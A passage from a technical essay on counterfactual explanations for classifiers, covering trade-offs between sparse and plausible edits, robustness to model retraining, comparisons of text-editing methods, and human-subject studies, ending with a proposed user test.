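| Give Me Some Credit | No plausibility term | 100% | 27.9 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Weighted | 100% | 25.6 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Floor | 60% | 18.3 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| German Credit | No plausibility term | 99.4% | 43.6 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
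| German Credit | Weighted | 99.4% | 28.8 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| German Credit | Floor | 99.4% | 29.9 | 4.4 | 2.1 |

On the first dataset, the floor made the explanations far more plausible but nearly doubled the distance and left 40% of the cases unanswered. The solver had two minutes per case, so an unanswered case may still have a solution. On German Credit, greater plausibility had almost no drawback, presumably because many changes of about the same size would have flipped the prediction and some of them were much likelier than others. The severity of the conflict differs between datasets, so it is worth measuring on one's own data before choosing a compromise.

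In *NICE*, Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) also found that plausibility trades off against sparsity and closeness across 40 tabular datasets. Their program starts from the nearest real case with the other label and copies its values into the original a few at a time. Users can choose a version that favours sparsity, closeness or plausibility.

Neither S-CFE nor LiCE transfers directly to text. S-CFE needs features that can change gradually, and LiCE needs fixed columns and a classifier small enough to write out as linear constraints.

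### A comparison of text methods from 2024

For text, McAleese and Keane compared five methods in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024). They explained BERT classifiers on 1,000 pieces of film reviews from SST-2 and 1,000 texts from QNLI. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, and the classifier decides whether the sentence answers the question. HotFlip and CLOSS could change at most 30% of the tokens, and FIZLE used GPT-4 Turbo. Edit distance here runs from 0 to 1, and perplexity is the median under GPT-2:

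| Method | SST-2: flip rate | SST-2: edit distance | SST-2: perplexity | QNLI: flip rate | QNLI: edit distance | QNLI: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.63 | 0.14 | 653 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 0.96 | 0.25 | 489 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 0.35 | 0.47 | 139 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive prompt | 0.88 | 0.30 | 277 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided prompt | 0.85 | 0.28 | 312 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 80 |

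No method is best on every criterion. If we put the SST-2 averages into the score above, HotFlip scores best for λ below about 0.19, FIZLE's naive prompt up to about 0.25, and Polyjuice beyond that, even though Polyjuice fails to flip the label in two out of three cases. We therefore have to remove invalid edits before comparing scores.

McAleese and Keane observed that more edits tend to raise perplexity for methods that substitute single words but, on SST-2, tend to lower it for models that rewrite the text. A substitution method leaves the rest of the sentence in place, so each new word has to fit wording meant for the old one, and every further substitution adds another possible mismatch. For example, "dull" may have to follow a "but" that was written for the word it replaced. A rewriting model can repair the surrounding words, and the more it replaces, the more of the text consists of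 wording that a language model can easily predict.

The pattern is only a tendency. On SST-2, CLOSS changed more of the text than HotFlip but still had lower perplexity, because it chooses among words that are likely under a language model. The rewriting methods show the opposite pattern on SST-2 and no clear pattern on QNLI, but there are only three of them.

On QNLI, FIZLE's naive prompt flipped 42% of the labels and CLOSS flipped 99%. McAleese and Keane suggest that on such tasks one cannot always tell which words matter without access to the classifier's gradients. It may matter more that CLOSS tests its candidates on the classifier and FIZLE does not. In later experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, such checks nearly doubled a language model's flip rate on a similar task. The 2024 figures therefore reflect the use of single attempts more than the limits of language models.

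The 99% figure also needs scrutiny, because CLOSS changed only about 5% of each QNLI text and nobody checked whether the correct answer had changed along with the prediction. Some of those edits may simply exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

### True to the model or true to the data

*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between sparser explanations that are "true to the model" and more plausible ones that are "true to the data". Part of the problem is that a change made only for plausibility looks the same as a change that affects the prediction.

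In their example, a model has six yes-or-no inputs and outputs yes if the first is on and either the second is on or both the third and fourth are. All six are on. A counterfactual turns off the first five, and the output becomes no. Turning off the first alone would have been enough. Turning off the second would have been enough only if the third or fourth was also turned off, and the fifth has no effect. A list of the five changes doesn't show these differences. Shapley values, which divide the credit for the flip among the changes, assign the five changes 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0, respectively.

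The same calculation largely settles the choice between B and C. If "slow and moving" is still positive, the calculation attributes all of edit C's effect to "dull" and none to "and". We can then show the reader C, which sounds natural, and mark "and" as a change made only for readability. An exact calculation takes at most 2ᵏ classifier calls for k changes, which is practical for short edits.

It leaves open what to do about edit A ("slow but qx"), which a plausibility filter would hide along with the weakness it exposes. Hiding the weakness may not matter in a tool that sorts film reviews, but it matters a great deal in a filter that blocks abusive messages, because people who discover that "qx" gets a message through will start to write it. The string then appears in the inputs the model receives in use, which makes it plausible by the definition used here.

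In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) propose that a counterfactual should be "only as plausible as the model permits". They call a counterfactual plausible if it could come from the real distribution of the target class, and faithful if it could come from the distribution the model has learned for that class. Their definition of faithfulness is narrower than the usual one, which is that an explanation reflects what drives the output.

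One can generate examples of a target class from a classifier by starting with a random input and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the classifier's raw score for that class, adding a little noise each time. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these generated examples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real ones.

Their method, ECCCo, minimises four quantities together: the classification loss, the distance from the original, the negative of the raw score for the target class, and a penalty for inputs on which the classifier is uncertain. It uses no separate model of the data. They compared it with REVISE, which does use one, and with the original search of Wachter and colleagues. These are the results on a housing dataset, where lower is better:

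| Model being explained | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary neural networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary neural networks | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Networks also trained to model the data | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Networks also trained to model the data | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Networks also trained to model the data | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |

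REVISE produced realistic examples for the ordinary networks, but the distribution those networks had learned does not support them. ECCCo and REVISE nearly agreed for the networks that had also learned to model the data, so the conflict between model and data shrinks as the model improves. In later work on training, Altmeyer and colleagues cite similar evidence that counterfactuals are more meaningful for models that resist adversarial examples.

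The case for ECCCo on ordinary networks is weaker than it looks. It improved faithfulness by only 7% over REVISE, even though it directly optimises something close to the faithfulness measure, and its counterfactuals were more than three times as implausible. They also tend to be further from the original input than those found by the search of Wachter and colleagues. ECCCo would be difficult to apply to text because, like S-CFE, it adjusts inputs gradually.

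A simpler option for text is to search twice, once with the plausibility limit and once without. If the unrestricted search regularly finds much smaller edits, the classifier is fragile, and the difference in edit size roughly measures how fragile it is.

### Whether explanations survive small changes

An explanation can be valid, plausible and sparse but not robust to small changes. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) consider small changes to the original input. Two loan applicants with nearly the same finances might get very different advice, with one needing a small rise in income and the other needing a large rise and several other changes. The researchers regard this as unfair, and measure instability as the expected distance between the counterfactuals for an input and for a slightly altered copy of it.

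For a linear classifier with d features, adding random noise of variance 1 to each feature provably moves the closest counterfactual by an expected squared distance of d − 1. The closest counterfactual lies directly across the decision boundary from the input, so it moves with the input parallel to the boundary but stays put when the input moves directly towards or away from it. This instability is a minor concern, since the noise moves the input itself by an expected squared distance of d. A more serious problem is that a small change in the input can change which features the explanation recommends altering. If raising income and reducing debt are almost equally short routes to a loan, a sparse explanation may recommend raising income to one applicant and reducing debt to another who is nearly identical.

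Artelt and colleagues found that plausible counterfactuals were more stable than the closest ones. Sadiku and colleagues found that adding a plausibility term also made sparse counterfactuals more stable on two datasets. This is probably because the term draws neighbouring inputs towards the same cluster of real examples.

A bank may also retrain its model before an applicant can act on a counterfactual, since raising her income may take a year. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, compared how well sparse counterfactuals and ones close to real data remain valid when a different, equally accurate model replaces the original. The ones close to real data remained valid more often but required larger changes.

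*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) reports a much broader test, with eight methods, four tabular datasets and eight kinds of model change. For each original network, they built 200 changed ones and counted how often each counterfactual still got the desired prediction. On every dataset, the method that stayed closest to the original input was not the most robust.

Robustness also depended on how the model changed. On a breast cancer dataset, one method's counterfactuals remained valid after 94% of small random shifts in the network's parameters but after only 11% of retrainings from different starting weights. The shifts changed about 1% of the networks' predictions on test data, while retraining changed nearly 5%. A guarantee against small parameter shifts is therefore weak evidence that a counterfactual will remain valid when a company retrains its model.

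Being near real data was not enough to make counterfactuals robust either. A baseline that used nearby training examples moved about as far as the robust methods, but its counterfactuals were 12 to 18 percentage points less likely to survive on three of the four datasets. RobX, the most robust method, also moves towards real examples, but only those around which the model's prediction is stable. Its counterfactuals survived at least 99.4% of the time in every test. Overshooting has diminishing returns, though. On one credit dataset, a stricter stability threshold raised the distance from 0.96 to 1.37 without making RobX noticeably more robust.

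*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) adjusts the trade-off with a single parameter, the minimum average probability that a group of models must assign to the desired class. Raising this minimum moves the counterfactual away from the decision boundary, towards inputs on which the models agree.

Finally, people may not carry out the recommended change exactly. *Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between tolerating such deviations and staying close to the original. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2022) distinguishes deviations in the features a person is told to change from deviations in those that should stay the same. For example, an applicant who is told to save more may save less than planned,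 which is the first kind, or save enough but lose her job, which is the second.

For random forests, a search that ignored robustness happened to find the same counterfactual as one that allowed for both kinds of deviation in 0% to 54% of cases, depending on the dataset. Robustness was also harder to achieve for the features that should stay the same. This is a drawback for sparse explanations, because the fewer features they change, the more they rely on the other features staying the same.

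All these robustness results come from tabular data. For text, the nearest evidence is the iFlip experiment, in which most edits written to flip BERT's predictions also flipped RoBERTa's. Anyone who can retrain a text classifier can test robustness directly by training several copies from different starting weights and counting how many copies' predictions each edit flips.

### Settings for three uses

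A developer debugging a classifier needs many small edits and can test any suspicion immediately. A low λ of 0.1 to 0.2 suits this purpose, with a loose limit to remove gibberish. The correct label doesn't have to change, because a flip caused by "touching" is the kind of bug the developer is looking for. The explanation doesn't have to hold after retraining either, although a flip that disappears in a retrained copy probably came from an accident of training.

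An auditor should choose the distance measure and the plausibility limit before seeing any results. B, C and D are all valid, so whoever sets λ afterwards can decide which explanation the public gets. The auditor should also search with and without the plausibility limit and report both results, along with the share of inputs that got no explanation. That share can be large. For example, most of the Facebook diffs had no explanation within five tokens.

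Someone affected by a decision needs a change that is possible in practice, so plausibility should be a hard limit. The explanation should contain few changes and identify any included only to keep the example realistic. It should also leave some margin in case the model is retrained, although this makes it less exact. If a bank's model approves the applicant from the first section at an income of £45,000, a retrained model might require slightly more. The bank could give both the income at which the current model would approve the loan and a higher one that would probably still be enough after retraining.

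Following even robust advice may change only the prediction. Sadiku and colleagues give the example of a patient diagnosed with COVID-19. Changing the symptoms that led to the diagnosis may reverse it but doesn't cure the infection.

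## Testing whether the explanation helps its reader

A program can check whether an edit flips the prediction, count the changed words and score the fluency, all without showing the edit to anyone. Good scores therefore don't show whether the constraints help people, and few researchers have tested this. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites a survey in which only about 21% of 100 studies of counterfactual explanations included a human evaluation.

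The scores don't match people's opinions well either. Liedeker and colleagues, whose raters hardly cared how many features had changed, found that other standard metrics generally correlated weakly with the ratings. The correlations also differed a lot between the three datasets, so a metric that matches readers' opinions on one dataset may not match them on another. Distance measures also reflect the designer's view of what counts as a large change, and *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) points out that users may disagree about how much effort a change takes.

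Opinions are only one of the outcomes that a study can measure:

| Outcome | What the reader does | Why a poor explanation may still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Guesses how the model will label a new input | It gives away the correct answer, and the model is usually right |
| Spotting errors | Judges whether a prediction is right | The reader could tell anyway, as the Facebook engineers perhaps could |
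| Learning the task | Makes decisions and gets feedback | Almost any worked example teaches something |
| Stated satisfaction | Rates the explanation | It sounds convincing |

Satisfaction is the easiest measure to collect, but it depends on what the researchers ask for. In the *iFlip* (2026) user study, they asked for edits that justify the new label.

### Learning to feed aliens

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) measured users' learning in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*. By their account, nobody had yet tested with users whether a plausibility constraint helps. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play a game called Alien Zoo. Each player starts with ten aliens and feeds them up to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree, a model made of if-then rules, turns the diet into a growth rate between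 0 and 2, and the game multiplies the size of the pack by that rate. Players have to discover that the pack grows with the amount of plant 2, but only if the diet also contains one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5.

The game lasted 12 rounds. After every second round, players saw their last two choices next to counterfactuals, which were diets that would have worked better. Half the players saw the better diets closest to their own choices. The other half saw only diets from the model's training data, a strict form of plausibility. Kuhl and colleagues expected the second group to learn more, because real examples should teach people how the data are distributed.

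Instead, the packs of the closest group grew faster and were significantly larger in rounds 11 and 12, although the groups did not differ significantly over the game as a whole. Judging by the published test statistics, the difference in round 12 would remain significant after correcting for comparing the groups in twelve rounds, but the one in round 11 would not. The closest group had 40 players and the training-data group had 34, after the researchers excluded 26 people who had rushed, failed attention checks or kept repeating the same answers. The effect was small, and Kuhl and colleagues want larger studies to confirm it.

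Because pack sizes compound, a gap that appears late in the game may not mean that the groups learned differently at that stage. A pack that grows 1.5-fold each round is more than twice as large after 12 rounds as one that grows 1.4-fold.

The groups gave similar ratings for usability and for helpfulness, which averaged 3.70 in the closest group and 3.64 in the training-data group. They also chose equally fast. When asked which plants mattered, the closest group got 2.85 of the five right on average and the training-data group 3.21, where guessing would give 2.5. That difference was not significant either, but it doesn't suggest that the closest group understood the rule better. Its members may have learned to choose good diets without being able to say why they were good.

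Kuhl and colleagues attribute the result to what people mean by "plausible". Psychologists have found that an imagined alternative seems more plausible the more it resembles what actually happened, which fits Lewis's idea of the closest possible world. Someone who knows nothing about alien diets cannot tell which ones are typical, so the closest counterfactual may have seemed more plausible. This is a guess, since the players did not rate plausibility. The researchers also mention that a near miss may motivate people, and that larger differences are harder to take in, which is one of the usual arguments for sparsity.

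The experiment does not isolate the effect of plausibility, because the diets from the training data were also further from what the player had chosen. The game was also a weak test of plausibility, because every combination of leaves was a legitimate diet and none was nonsense like edit A ("slow but qx"). The training sample was too small to contain more than a third of the combinations, so a diet could count as implausible merely because it was not in the sample.

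Readers of film reviews and programs usually know the domain, unlike the game's players, so a strange edit will distract them or make them doubt the tool. Words and program elements also depend on each other, whereas players could change any plant without affecting the rest. The result probably carries over best to novices who learn from repeated feedback, such as new content moderators learning how a filter behaves. It is still a reason to be wary of plausibility constraints that make edits much larger.

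### What central bankers thought of edited texts

In *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025) consulted people who know the domain. The study used sentences from the US central bank's speeches, minutes and press conferences, and a RoBERTa classifier that labels each sentence hawkish (favouring tighter monetary policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral.

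The researchers compared three generators, Polyjuice, PPLM and RELITC. PPLM is the method for steering GPT-2 that GYC builds on. RELITC masks the words that matter most to the classifier, then fills the gaps one at a time with a masked language model that takes the target label into account. Each generator wrote five candidates per sentence, and the researchers kept the one to which the classifier gave the highest score for the target label. If the classifier assigned that label to none of them, the researchers kept one at random.

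Native English speakers rated the fluency of edits to 100 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, with five ratings per edit. Central-bank employees rated the edits to only five of these sentences, for both fluency and plausibility:

| | Polyjuice | PPLM | RELITC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Edit distance | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Perplexity | 91 | 37 | 101 |
| Faithfulness score (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
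| Fluency, lay readers, 100 sentences | 3.40 | 2.86 | 3.43 |
| Fluency, lay readers, the experts' five sentences | 3.44 | 2.48 | 3.96 |
| Fluency, experts | 3.45 | 2.26 | 3.90 |
| Plausibility, experts | 2.45 | 1.83 | 2.12 |

Perplexity ranked the generators in the reverse order of the fluency ratings. PPLM had by far the best perplexity because each token is predictable, but it had the worst ratings, partly because it writes to a fixed length and often stops in the middle of a sentence. Across individual edits, perplexity had almost no correlation with lay readers' fluency ratings (−0.06).

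Edit distance did better, with larger edits getting lower fluency ratings from lay readers (a correlation of −0.21) and experts (−0.56). Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that both groups prefer methods that make minimal changes. But the original sentences were well written, so edits that keep more of them will almost automatically read better, and a sentence left unchanged would presumably have got the highest rating.

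None of the automatic scores correlated significantly with the experts' plausibility ratings, which were low for every generator. RELITC's edits read best but misused technical terms. For example, it changed a sentence saying that "the expansion in economic activity" was still robust to say that "the impact of the response" was, and the experts could not tell what this meant. Polyjuice introduced fewer technical terms, so it had fewer chances to misuse them. Lay readers can therefore replace experts in rating fluency, where the two groups' averages differed by at most 0.22, but probably not in rating plausibility.

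The faithfulness score was consistent with the readers' ratings of RELITC's fluency, but it ranked PPLM well above Polyjuice, even though readers preferred Polyjuice on every rating. The score itself is doubtful because GPT-4o did best on it in a further test on 25 sentences, although its prompt contained no information about how the classifier works. Dobiczek and colleagues attribute this result to the score's heavy dependence on the flip rate, which was 88% for GPT-4o.

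The experts' definition of plausibility also required the edit to express the target sentiment, so an edit that exposed a mistake by the classifier would get a low rating, however informative it was. Because nobody had to use the explanations for a task, the study shows which edits people consider well written, but not which ones help them understand the classifier. One expert repeatedly complained about missing capital letters, which a tool can easily restore before it shows the text.

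### Presenting edits that cannot be made short

Some inputs have no short valid edit, and a typical MiCE edit to a film review changes around 40 words. One remedy is to keep the edit but rank its changes by importance, as Bhan and colleagues proposed along with TIGTEC. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) describes a simple way to do this with integrated gradients, taking the original text as the starting point:

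importance(i) = Σⱼ (e′ᵢⱼ − eᵢⱼ) · (average of ∂s/∂eᵢⱼ on the straight line from x to x′)

Here eᵢⱼ and e′ᵢⱼ are the components of token i's vector before and after the edit, and s is the classifier's score for the new label. The importances add up to the total change in the score. A tool can shade each changed word by its importance, so in edit C ("slow and dull"), "dull" would probably appear dark and "and" pale. For long edits, these importances take far less computation than exact Shapley values. The same paper also uses the ranking to refine an edit, generating it again with the important changes as a guide to keep more of the original.

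The points on that line don't correspond to real texts, so the ranking may partly reflect how the classifier behaves on meaningless input. A simple check is to apply only the top few changes to the original and run the classifier. If they flip the label and the text still makes sense, they are a better explanation than the full edit. For code, I would rank a renamed variable as one change, however often the name occurs.

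Another remedy is to summarise the edit in prose. Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) did this for a film recommender in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*. Their counterfactuals are lists of films whose removal from a user's viewing history would push the top recommendation out of the top five. The lists averaged 10 to 21 films, depending on the method. They gave a language model the genres and release years of up to 20 removed films and up to 20 others from the user's history, and it wrote a phrase such as "comedy and drama films from 1990s".

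They scored each summary in two ways:

- Correctness is the share of the removed films that the summary describes.
- Informativeness is correctness minus the share of the user's other films that the summary also describes.

Even after the researchers trained the language models to write better summaries, average correctness ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 and informativeness from 0.08 to 0.22. A typical summary left out about half or more of the films that mattered and often described many that didn't. One published example, "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s", described 25% of the removed films and 45% of the others, yet it got full marks for linguistic quality, and a user would have no way of noticing the problem.

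The same can happen with text. Suppose a classifier relies on the score in a review, and a long edit turns an enthusiastic review negative by rewriting the praise and changing 7/10 to 4/10. "The review became more critical" is a fair summary, but it omits the only change that mattered to the classifier. Cahlik and colleagues' measures would not detect this because they count all the removed items equally. A summary is safer if its writer gets the importance ranking and the reader can see the top changes word for word. One can also test a summary by making only the changes it describes and checking whether the prediction flips.

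### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers first saw a question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the model's answer to the follow-up. They then did the same while also seeing the model's explanation of its first answer. These explanations were ordinary prose, but the method also works for edited inputs.

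Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. The explanations mainly made people more confident, raising their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. They helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but sometimes they misled people who had been right. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

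Language models are a poor substitute for the volunteers. On the same questions, a language model acting as judge agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The judges also seemed to benefit far more from the explanations than people did, with average gains of about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger. But the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. In one setting, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 71.2% because the explanation led it to answer more questions, while its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell slightly, from 76.9% to 75.7%.

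This should temper the results of a follow-up without human participants, which is nevertheless useful for deciding how to present edits. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5-mini predict how three small open models would answer a second question about a passage. Its gains in exactly matching the model's answer depended on the form of the explanation:

| What the explanation gave | Gain in percentage points |
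|---|---|
| The most influential word or short span | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The selected evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Fluent rewriting added little, and single words were nearly useless. Some of the larger gains come from information about the passage rather than the model, since one model's reasoning also helped the judge predict the other models. Still, it seems wise to show changed words in their sentences instead of in a list.

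### A test for one's own tool

To find out whether plausible or sparse edits help readers more, a practitioner can run a similar test on a text classifier with two labels. Choose 24 texts for which the closest valid edit and the closest plausible one differ, and compare four conditions:

| Condition | What readers see besides the text and its label |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Real example | An unedited text with the other label |
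| Closest edit | The valid edit with the fewest changed words |
| Plausible edit | The shortest valid edit that passes the fluency limit |

The real example is there because any additional labelled text reveals something about the classifier, so an edit should have to beat it.

For each text, an evaluator can write two new ones without looking at the explanations, run the classifier on them, and ask readers to predict its labels. The new texts should include plenty that the classifier gets wrong, because otherwise readers can do well just by giving the correct answer. For "The film is slow but moving", one of the new texts could be "The plot is thin but touching". If the classifier labels it negative because it relies on the word "moving" to recognize positive reviews, readers will predict this only if the explanation has taught them something about the classifier.

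The instructions should tell readers to predict the classifier's label, not to give their own opinion. Readers must choose a label for every text and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Each reader sees every text once, in one condition, and the conditions rotate between readers. Showing each text once avoids a weakness of the volunteer study, in which people may have improved only because they considered the question twice.

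The main outcome is the difference in accuracy between the closest and the plausible edits. Confidence on wrong predictions is worth reporting too, because an explanation that raises it does harm. With 40 readers, each condition gets 40 × 24 × 2 / 4 = 480 predictions. If about 60% are correct, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is:

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 480) ≈ 0.032

The test would therefore usually detect a difference of ten percentage points. The uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than this suggests, because predictions by the same reader or about the same text are not independent. Detecting a difference of two points, like the one among Hong and Roth's volunteers, would take about 9,400 predictions per condition, but a difference that small would rarely be a good reason to prefer one kind of edit.
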